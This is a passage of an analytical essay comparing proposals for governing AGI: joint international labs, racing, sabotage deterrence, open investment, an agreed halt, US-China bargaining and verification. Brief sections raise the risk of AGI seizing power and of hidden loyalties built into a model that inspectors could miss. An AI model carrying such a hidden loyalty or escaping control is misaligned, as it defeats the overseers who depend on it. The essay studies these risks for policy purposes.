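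He tentatively concludes that an international project is the best of the feasible options. The note is work in progress from a line of research he does not plan to continue, and he expects many of its details to be wrong. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also favours an American-led partnership of allies and companies, but as one of four institutions, alongside national regulation, an inspection agency and a non-proliferation treaty.

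### The designs compared

| Design | Members | Votes | Funding | Monopoly? | Who controls the weights | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Open to all countries | No rule proposed | Member states | Yes, worldwide | One isolated laboratory | Equitable shares for signatories |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Governments and companies | No rule proposed | Member states and development programmes | No | The Collaborative or its suppliers | Affordable access for poorly served countries |
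| AI Safety Project | Risk-conscious governments, companies and civil society at first | No rule proposed | Collective contributions | No | Mostly the companies | Public safety research |
| Bengio's network | Democracies | Joint oversight through an umbrella body | Mostly governments | No | Several independent laboratories | Safe applications for universities and industry |
| European CERN for AI | EU and partner countries | Final control with members | €35 billion over three years, with some private money | No | The project, with tiered access | Dividends, data and research for members |
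| Bridge-power partnership | Mid-sized AI powers | Supervision by members, with independent managers | Money, computing power, data or staff | No | Founders to decide | Licences and guaranteed access |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, with others able to buy in | By shares, with 52 percent for the United States | Sale of shares | Yes, if the limits hold | Split between founders | Profits, including 10 percent for countries in good standing |

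Only MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would end the race, and both depend on limits on training outside the project, which are becoming harder to set. MacAskill's plan is the only one of the seven with detailed voting rules, which make it easier to criticise but also much closer to something governments could negotiate over.

### Bureaucracy, concentrated power and theft

A project that answers to several governments may be slow, which could let a competitor overtake it. Forethought proposes giving the other members a say in only a few decisions and leaving the rest to the United States. Intelsat's history lends this some support, since its members signed the interim agreement only two years after Congress created COMSAT. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* relies instead on managers who are free to act.

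The first answer is weaker than it seems, because MacAskill's list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model. Google released four models in about six weeks in the autumn of 2026. A project releasing models at that rate would need to hold a two-thirds vote every week or two, or let members approve whole classes of models in advance.

When MacAskill compares his plan with well-regulated companies, he takes the objection about concentrated power most seriously. He replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely than a single country to turn authoritarian, because each member will demand protection from the others and because the typical democratic leader is less likely to want a dictatorship than a single one picked at random.

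That reply holds for major decisions. On ordinary ones, the typical leader's views make no difference because the American president's representatives always have a majority. The split weights and shutdown switches are the stronger safeguard, but they also have a weakness. Someone has to decrypt a model to run it, and American soldiers could reach half the machines, so the partners' switches would have to work before anyone could disable them.

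The timing of renegotiation is another difficulty. MacAskill copies Intelsat's promise to renegotiate, and sets the deadline at five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. The Europeans gained from waiting to renegotiate Intelsat because they were catching up with the United States. If AGI gave the United States a decisive advantage, its partners would have much less bargaining power at the talks than they have today.

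A joint project would also be an obvious target for spies. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that secrecy is possible with enough effort, and cite the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak. Soviet spies worked inside that project, however, which weakens the example. MacAskill accepts that involving more countries could make security harder than in an American project, but expects it to be better than it is at companies now. He would also give outsiders a share of the profits so that they have less reason to steal. That might satisfy countries that want the money, but it would do little to reassure those that fear what the members could do with AGI.

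## The rival proposals: a national lead, widely owned companies, an agreed halt

A joint project would require the United States to share control of AGI, companies to give up much of their business, and everyone else to trust that one laboratory could make AGI safe. People who doubt one or more of these things have proposed alternatives. Some would rather the United States and its allies reach AGI first and bargain from strength. Bostrom has suggested leaving AGI to companies in which the whole world can invest. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to agree that nobody will build superintelligence for now, and perhaps for decades.

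### A lead for the democracies

In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of AI chips, scale up its AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy, until its opponents were better off accepting the same bargain than competing. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies keeping the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. The physicist Max Tegmark, who quotes the passage in *The Hopium Wars*, reports that Amodei and RAND call the strategy the "entente".

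Others want a national project. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the same year that the free world's survival would be at stake in the race to AGI. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper ad that read "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

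This is close to what Istvan wanted in 2015, but the reasoning has become more explicit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind it:

- Someone can build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while rivals do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
- A country's security depends on which state gets that advantage.
- Other states are racing to AGI, or probably will.

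Supporters of racing often accept that AGI is dangerous. But they argue that slowing AI down would also slow safety research, because safety researchers need powerful models to study and may need them as assistants.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of why a government might race even if it takes the danger seriously. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, then in their view building carries half the risk of holding back. Leaders who care above all about national survival will build it, even though they believe doing so might end humanity.

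Katzke and Futerman oppose racing. The example favors it only while China's 20 percent stays fixed. If an agreement with inspections cut that figure to 5 percent, holding back would be the safer choice.

Amodei has since changed his mind about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI's capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on its risks can keep up, though he still warned that not building AI might simply leave it to authoritarian powers. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, Amodei still wants the democracies to stay ahead of China while they slow down, whereas Trump opposes any slowdown.

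### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue that racing would be a mistake even if the racers' main assumptions are right. They suppose that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They ask how a rational rival would respond under those conditions.

For the advantage to be decisive, superintelligence would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. China and Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to their existence. They would have reason to attack its data centres or chip factories before it finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways:

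- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and it would have no need to race either.
- It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely when the project needs enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity.
- Its rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

Good security doesn't solve the problem. If rivals can steal the model, they keep up. If they can't, they have more reason to attack.

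Even if the project survives all this, its lead will be decisive only if AI improves extremely fast around that point, which is also when its developers would find it hardest to control. If they do control it, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over the rest of the world, and the country might lose the democracy it had raced to protect.

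The argument is strong against Aschenbrenner, who expects complete dominance. It is weaker against someone who wants a modest lead in AI for ordinary economic and military reasons, an aim that Katzke and Futerman say need not involve a race to superintelligence. Amodei's entente falls in between, because he said that even a temporary advantage would be enough but hoped it would last.

The dispute is partly about which game theory model fits the countries' situation. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, each should race, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think they are in a trust dilemma, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and change the values assigned to its outcomes. The table shows what one country receives in each case.

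| Outcome | Case for racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, revised | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. With Katzke and Futerman's values, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a country should hold back if

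p > 1/9

or about 11 percent. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still keep the peace.

The revised values in the middle column give restraint much weaker support. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, racing is no longer always better. But it is never worse, and it is better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival would still race. They stress that only the order of the values matters, and they argue that cooperation has further benefits. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a country should hold back when p is above 50 percent. The case against racing therefore depends heavily on how much better mutual restraint is than the alternatives, which neither pair of authors can measure.

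Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign a lower value to a mutual race because technical safety research addresses only one of the dangers, that AGI itself seizes power. It does not stop people from misusing an obedient AGI, prevent a war to stop a rival from getting one, or keep society from gradually handing its decisions to machines. Racing also weakens the research. A test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use if competition keeps everyone from stopping, and if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation.

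They put a lower value on winning alone because a small lead may not be decisive. An AI at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, and a rival that is slightly behind can steal models or sabotage the leader. In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) also asks Amodei how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and engineers matter too. Yet Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

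Whether China is racing at all is disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in July 2025 that no AGI race was under way, since governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were free to download. They feared that Americans who assumed a race was inevitable would start one. Transformer describes how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to argue against regulation, as when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that limits on facial recognition would leave American companies behind. The companies benefit from this idea, which is a reason to check it but doesn't make it false. Governments still supply little of the money for advanced AI, but remarks like Trump's "whoever wins AI wins", which Kumari quotes, could persuade Beijing that a race has begun.

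Tegmark goes further than either pair of authors. He calls the contest a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either builds AGI, because he expects it to arrive before anyone knows how to control it. One reader of his essay thought the real disagreement was over whether losing control of AI or permanent authoritarian rule is worse or more likely, which seems right. Someone who fears a dictatorship much more than a rogue AI can accept most of Tegmark's essay and still want the democracies to build AGI first.

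Tegmark instead proposes that each country adopt binding safety standards out of self-interest and develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific purposes. Companies would have to show that AGI was safe before building it, with numerical limits on the risk like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. The United States and China could later press other countries to adopt similar standards. This plan requires less trust between rivals than a treaty would, but it depends on a clear line between tools and AGI. That line is harder to draw now that companies sell general-purpose models that some of their executives regard as a kind of AGI.

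### The threat of sabotage

Wang also co-wrote one of the best-known warnings about what would happen if a country tried to win outright. The same year as his advertisement, he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, the paper argued that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into an insurmountable advantage.

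They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. A state might begin with covert sabotage and move on to open cyberattacks. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the last resort as physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that AI training needs. If every state expected these attacks, none would try to build superintelligence alone.

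For this to work, governments have to agree on where the danger begins. A nuclear explosion is hard to mistake, but an AI project advances gradually, and a government might fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was close to success. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that sabotaging data centres doesn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms. As algorithms improve, a smaller and less visible site is enough. If companies meanwhile learn to defend themselves against hackers, missiles may be the only threat left.

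So deterrence might gain some time, but it would also create a new way for a war to start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether that risk is greater than the risk of war in an open race. They prefer agreements backed by inspections and penalties such as economic sanctions, with deterrence as a fallback.

A joint project that leaves China out faces the same threat. MacAskill's nine founding countries would include no state likely to feel endangered by their success. A share of the profits and a promise about its sovereignty might reassure China, but if China expected the project to gain a decisive advantage, it would have the same reason to attack as if the United States acted alone.

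### Companies that anyone can own

In 2014 Bostrom wanted developers to collaborate, but his more recent proposal keeps companies in charge. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI under government rules and sell their shares around the world. The companies would receive strong assurances that no government will seize them. He does not say whether one company or several would be better.

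In his main example, people, pension funds and governments everywhere can buy into a single American company, which he calls AGI Corp. America's rivals can buy in too, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one country. All three classes of share pay out part of the profits, but a class A share has 1 vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A. The company might sell the other two only to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, and reserve some class C shares for its founders and other key parties.

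These figures are only illustrations, but the voting classes could matter more than the 20 percent limit. If the company issued 900 million class A shares, 90 million class B and 10 million class C, the class C shareholders would own 1 percent of the company and have 85 percent of the votes. A foreign government that bought 200 million class A shares would own a fifth of the company and have less than 2 percent of the votes. Bostrom says that votes should ideally be spread widely too, which would require much smaller differences in votes per share between the classes.

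The American government would keep its power to regulate the company, block unsafe products and even halt development. In return it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The company could put data centres and model weights abroad, so that a seizure in America would not capture everything. Bostrom also suggests switches that keep data centres running only while enough countries send coded messages. If at least four of nine countries had to send them, six would have to withhold their messages to stop the machines.

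### Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat compared

Bostrom objects to a national project because an American one would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people. He measures the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. An American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. Share ownership worldwide probably scores 0.90–0.92, so open investment would be somewhat more equal.

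The difference is small, and the comparison is generous to his proposal because the worldwide figure covers all shares, while founders and early investors hold much of the leading AI companies. The figure also measures wealth, not power, which would be far more concentrated than profits under the voting scale above. His stronger point is that investors in many countries would at least own something.

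He thinks a "CERN for AGI" would be fairer than a national project and perhaps more acceptable to the great powers. But it would need huge public funding, take a long time to set up and struggle to keep secrets with staff from all over the world.

He finds Intelsat closest to his own model, since it was partly a business. The main difference is that his would admit private investors. Politically powerful shareholders would then have a personal reason to resist a seizure, and governments would not have to provide all the money. He concedes that other countries might see a government-run project as more legitimate, and might get better tax terms from it.

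In a later version of the paper, Bostrom adds that American law protects property better than treaties. Congress can override a treaty with a later law, but the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, including a foreigner's. His best example is the Manhattan Project, a joint effort with Britain and, to a lesser extent, Canada. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation should continue after the war, but in 1946 Congress cut the allies off, and Britain had to develop a bomb at its own expense.

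That is a serious warning for anyone who wants partners to rely on an American promise about AGI. But compensation may not be enough either. Bostrom recalls that the United States took the Black Hills from the Sioux in the 1870s in breach of a treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land. Shareholders in a seized AGI company might likewise be paid for their shares but lose the vote they needed.

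### Profit and races under open investment

Bostrom describes his model as "basically the status quo", or rather as something the status quo partly resembles. When he wrote, Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded, and OpenAI and Anthropic were private. Anthropic listed in November 2026, and Gulf investors have put money into OpenAI and xAI. None of this required a treaty or new institution, which supports his claim that the model is practical. Only the assurances to foreign owners would need a political decision.

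One of the 2015 writers' two complaints about profit was that a company would enrich a few people. Wider ownership helps with that if ordinary investors can buy in before others have taken most of the gains. In the discussion below the paper, a commenter who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation objected that the plan would legitimise a vast windfall for founders and early investors. Someone replied by suggesting an extra 10 percent tax on gains above, say, $1 trillion, but warned against taking back what people had earned under the existing rules.

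Hibbard made the other complaint, that a machine told to maximise profit might harm people even if its owners meant well. Sharing the profits more widely would not change what the machine is told to do. Bostrom expects AGI to affect shareholders' lives so deeply that they would care about more than dividends, and a company with a legal public mission would have more freedom to act on their other concerns. However, small shareholders rarely direct a company's research, and those with the most votes may have the most to gain from developing AGI quickly.

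Open investment would reduce the pressure to race only a little. In the 2013 model that Bostrom wrote with Armstrong and Shulman, a team takes fewer risks if it loses less when a rival wins. Suppose two teams with the maximum enmity of 1 each buy a fifth of the other, and that this cuts their enmity to 0.8. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, the chance of disaster falls from 50 to about 38 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2, it falls from 80 to 75 percent. The reduction may be even smaller for governments, since dividends would do little to make up for a rival's military power.

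Bostrom accepts that owning shares would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects today, though it might make those projects less urgent. He also accepts that several competing companies would have less room to pause than one. Licensing a single company would solve that problem within the United States, but it would give that company the same dangerous monopoly as a joint project, with shareholders voting instead of governments.

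Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow if AI improves very quickly, so officials might then have to work inside the company and make decisions alongside its managers. The more involved they become, the less a foreign investor can trust the promise that the company will stay independent.

### An agreed halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody should build superintelligence yet. They say that nobody knows how to make it pursue the goals its developers intend, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They point out that Amodei himself puts the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25 percent, so opponents of AI are not the only people who give estimates like this.

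The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its first executive council. An American pause would otherwise last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, by their estimate, and a pause by the two countries alone perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. The agreement's main rules are:

- No one may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, and runs above 10^22 need approval and monitoring.
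- Groups of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in monitored facilities.
- Governments must find existing AI chips and track new ones.
- No one may do research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement impossible to check.

People could keep using existing models and developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. States that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, with stronger measures in reserve.

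The ban on research is the hardest part to accept, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it too. They justify it with an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 operations could match one of 10^24 today after a little over four years, and runs below 10^22 would need no permission. A single invention can also bring a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

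Anthropic's recent figures on how much algorithmic improvements have contributed to its models strengthen the case for this ban but also make it harder to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but to detect banned research they would have to interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and rely on spies. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

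Katzke and Futerman write that arms control inspections in general have to reveal enough to show that a country is keeping its promise, but not so much that they endanger its security. They expected this to be manageable for AI because a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That is less convincing when the leading companies are developing their most powerful systems and their commercial products together. Katzke and Futerman did warn that more efficient algorithms would make control harder.

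A long halt could also delay cures that would save lives. Amodei says he feels urgency partly because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would lose some of AI's benefits, give up America's lead and risk governments abusing their new surveillance powers. They reply that a company or government with an obedient superintelligence would threaten freedom much more.

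They argue against relying on AI to do the safety research because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones too dangerous to trust. This is a good reason not to count on such help, but it does not show that decades without better models to study would produce a solution, and they don't claim to know how long one would take. They also admit that the political will for the agreement does not exist, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

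### Would a joint laboratory know when to stop?

*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the idea of having a single international laboratory work carefully on AGI under a worldwide ban. It argues that the laboratory would not know how to build superintelligence safely, just as alchemists who pool their efforts still can't turn lead into gold.

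Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the laboratory's leaders to give way under pressure. Those leaders would have to spend decades refusing thousands of proposals from scientists promising cures and wealth. At Chernobyl, operators went ahead with a fatal safety test after three earlier attempts had failed, and NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after three delays. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if an AI safety test failed three times, people would probably go ahead the fourth time to avoid the embarrassment of another delay.

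Two disasters are not enough to establish a limit of three postponements. The number also depends on how one counts, since according to the page's notes NASA had postponed Challenger three times and called off the launch once more. A fair test would include forgotten cases in which managers postponed a launch or experiment a fourth time. Whatever the number, a laboratory with no competitors could still rush because its staff, funders and member governments wanted results.

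Better rules might help. A joint project could require several governments to approve each step, so that only going ahead would need agreement. MacAskill's shutdown switches are another safeguard. OpenAI's and Anthropic's delays in 2026 also show that developers can stop despite commercial pressure, though only for weeks. But none of this answers the point about alchemists, because if nobody can tell a safe superintelligence from a dangerous one, the members might all approve a dangerous one.

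Supporters of a halt therefore accept most of the 2015 argument. They agree that rivals who expect to gain by being first will take too many risks. Their inspection plan also relies on the argument's first premise, since they can monitor AI development only while it needs scarce and expensive chips. But they reject the inference that a better builder would produce a safer AGI.

Some proposals for a halt leave room for a joint project later. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban, along with years of success in alignment research. Hausenloy and colleagues would open their laboratory, MAGIC, when the ban began. Both plans use the same limit of 10^24 operations and need the United States and China to enforce it. Governments that agreed on the ban could decide about the laboratory later.

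## Would the United States and China take part?

A joint laboratory and an agreed ban both need the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. On present evidence, the United States would not join a project on equal terms with China. China has more reason to join, but it has not proposed such a project either.

### What each side would give up and gain

A country leading in AI would give up the chance to win alone if it joined a coalition. President Trump made this point in September 2026, after the Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited Washington. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The United States would also lose some of its leverage from chip export controls, and its companies would have to share their trade secrets.

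The country that is behind in AI would gain technology from a joint project, and a say over a system that others might otherwise use against it. It would gain less from a halt. Under the MIRI agreement, for instance, people could keep using existing models but nobody could train new ones as large, so the country behind would stay behind. If the two governments want any agreement, the leader should therefore prefer limits on training, while the follower should prefer a joint project.

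In principle, the United States and China could settle this by dividing the project unequally. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a country, a race has probability d of ending in disaster for both, and a joint project has a 5 percent chance of doing so. A country that expects to win with probability q gets q(1 − d) on average from racing and 0.95s from a joint project in which its share is s. If both countries agree that the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning, an 80–20 split leaves both better off whenever a race is more likely than a joint project to end in disaster.

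The bargain gets harder if they disagree about the odds. If the United States puts its own chance at 80 percent and China puts its own at 40 percent, a split can satisfy both only if

(0.8 + 0.4)(1 − d) ≤ 0.95

To take part, the United States and China would both have to believe that racing carries at least a 21 percent chance of disaster. The calculation also overstates the appeal of the joint project, because it assumes the partners can divide control over AGI like money.

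Estimates of the American lead vary widely. Trump said it was at least a year and perhaps two, while ChinaTalk's estimate is about half a year. China Daily's *US urged to collaborate more in the field of AI* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who found the best Chinese models only 3 percent behind on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Nobody can convert a gap in scores directly into months, and China Daily is a state newspaper with a reason to choose a figure that flatters China. If the gap is closing, the United States has less to give up by sharing, but that matters only if its leaders believe the gap is closing.

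### How the choice changes if nobody can win safely

Even a fair split would be worth little if either country cheated. China might use what its engineers learned in the project to build a second AGI in secret. The United States might do the same, or use its control of the chips to shut China out once the system worked.

How tempting this is depends on what each side expects from winning. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025) ranks the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Its ranks for AGI are on the left below, and its ranks for fishing, once everyone sees that overfishing ruins the catch, are on the right. The essay argues that the AGI ranks would move towards the fishing ranks if racers expected to lose control of what they built.

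| What happens | Each thinks it could win and stay in control | Both think nobody can win safely |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the agreement | 3 | 4 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Only the other country races | 1 | 1 |

On the left, a country does better to race whatever the other does. On the right, a country does best to keep the agreement if the other keeps it, and to race if the other races. So if both countries believe in the danger, neither is tempted to cheat, but each still fears that the other will. Inspections would still be necessary, though their task would be easier.

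Each government also has to know that the other has changed its mind. An American president who thought AGI uncontrollable might still race if he believed that Beijing expected to win. This fear would go away only if both governments were certain that any race would destroy everyone, because racing in response would then achieve nothing.

American officials still talk about AI as a race. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said on 20 November, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). His administration uses "SI", short for "super intelligence", to mean AI in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that the United States must stay ahead and that its own laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

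The Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, sounds closer to the right-hand column. China Daily reports that he wants the two countries to install "guardrails and brakes" together. But a country that is behind benefits from a slowdown whatever it believes about safety, and Trump concluded that this was the motive, telling reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress". According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators had been similarly suspicious in July, when they thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. As long as each side treats the other's caution as a tactic, neither will learn whether the other is really worried about safety.

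Both governments may also overestimate what they would gain by building AGI first. The consensus at Perry World House's 2025 meeting was that AI would neither eliminate a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons nor suddenly allow total victory. act65 assumes instead that whoever comes second to superintelligence would be unable to strike back. If the experts were right, losing the race would be bad but survivable, and a partner's cheating would be less frightening. The two governments would also have less reason to build AGI together.

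### The Baruch Plan

The United States once offered to put a technology of this importance under international ownership, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. In early 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, proposed an international authority that would own or control the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material.

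The committee did not think inspecting national plants would be enough. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can look much like one that makes material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what the owners intended. If the authority alone were allowed to run such plants, anyone else who ran one would plainly be breaking the rules. The authority's researchers would also keep up with the field and know what to look for. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized those on its territory would not gain much of a lead.

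Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He had added penalties for violators that no Security Council member could veto. Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge, but in stages and only once the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Security Council could not act without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

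The Soviet government had several reasons to refuse. It would have had to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans still had the bombs and the knowledge of how to make them. America's friends had a majority at the United Nations and would probably have had one in the new authority, so without a veto the Soviet Union could not have blocked penalties against itself. Stalin had already started a crash programme to build a bomb, and many historians doubt that he would have given it up on any terms. If they are right, a better-designed plan would also have failed.

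Most of these reasons apply to AGI:

- **Order of steps.** China would be asked to stop its own projects or open them to inspection before it knew whether the joint project would share anything valuable. The problem is smaller than in 1946, because China already has models close to the best American ones and the Soviet Union had no bomb.
- **Votes.** In MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", the United States would have 52 percent of the votes. If China joined on those terms, it would be in the position Gromyko rejected.
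- **Inspection.** In 1946 secrecy was mainly a Soviet concern. Now American companies also have secrets that they would not want a rival's inspectors to see.
- **Work under way.** Companies in both countries already compete to build better models and earn money from them, so a joint project would have to stop or absorb a large industry.

In 1946 the United States led in atomic technology and offered to put it under international control, but the Soviet Union refused. The United States leads in AI in 2026 but is making no such offer, which makes agreement less likely. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in September that the country rejects "a globalist scheme of control" for AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

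The nuclear powers did reach agreements later, including a partial test ban in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. By then the United States and the Soviet Union both had large arsenals, and neither treaty required them to own anything jointly. This suggests that rivals accept limits more easily when they are roughly equal. act65 warns that there may not be decades to develop such agreements for AI, and that AI lacks the physical signs, such as shock waves from a test, that help countries verify nuclear agreements.

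### What inspectors would have to check

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping to it. A joint project needs one kind of verification inside the laboratory and another everywhere else.

Inside, the members would want to know:

- whether the engineers are training the model that the members approved, with the agreed data and goals
- whether anyone has built in a hidden loyalty to one country
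- whether anyone has copied the weights
- who is using the finished model, and for what
- whether the model passed its safety tests before work on the next one began

The inspectors would at least know where to look, and members could put their own staff in the building. Hidden loyalties would be the hardest thing to detect, because methods for working out a model's goals from its weights are still imperfect. A member with few expert engineers might have full access and still miss something its partners had built into the model.

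Each country has to show that it is not building AGI anywhere outside the laboratory. Inspectors can only visit data centres they know about, so they would need records of who buys advanced chips, where the chips are and how much electricity large sites use. They would also have to look abroad, since a developer can rent computing power in another country. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on 16 November partly to stop Chinese organisations from renting advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

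By a rough estimate, a hidden site could use no more power than many ordinary data centres. Suppose a secret project trains its model with 10^26 operations. According to Jared Kaplan, that is more than Anthropic used for most of the Claude models it released in 2026. The run would take six months on about 16,000 chips, if each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would use about 22 megawatts. If the computing needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, as MIRI's researchers estimate, the project would need only about 1,800 chips and 2.5 megawatts two years later.

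That covers only a final training run. A secret project would also need computing power for experiments and probably hundreds of skilled people, and someone might notice them missing from their usual jobs. Inspectors would therefore have a fair chance of finding a large programme but a much poorer chance with a small one that started with stolen weights.

Inspections are useful if they catch cheating early enough for other countries to respond, even if they miss some violations. If a secret project needs a year to overtake the joint one and inspectors usually find such projects within four months, other countries will usually have at least eight months to apply pressure or speed up their own work. That margin shrinks if AI research becomes much faster.

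The Acheson–Lilienthal committee's idea would help here too, because the joint project's researchers would know the latest methods and could recognise a suspicious site more easily than inspectors from outside the field. But commercial training and a secret AGI project use the same chips and much the same methods, so a violation would be as simple to define as it was for uranium plants only if companies stopped training their own large models.

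### What governments agreed in 2026

Governments signed or announced several AI initiatives in 2026, and none of them provides for building AGI together.

| Initiative | Date | Taking part | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Launched December 2025, with a wider statement in June 2026 | The United States and about two dozen partners | Trade and supply chains |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Signed 16 July | 29 countries at first, including China and Russia | Rules, and help for developing countries |
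| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Announced 26 September | The United States and China | Risk |
| Kyoto Vision | Announced 4 October | The United States and 16 others | Science policy and access to AI tools |
| Shenzhen talks | 19 November | The United States and China | Risk, mainly in military use |

The United States started Pax Silica to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI models. At its second summit in June, 35 governments signed a broader statement on AI cooperation, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. The statement covers joint research and computing infrastructure as well as energy and minerals, but its aim is to strengthen the partners' industries and reduce their reliance on China.

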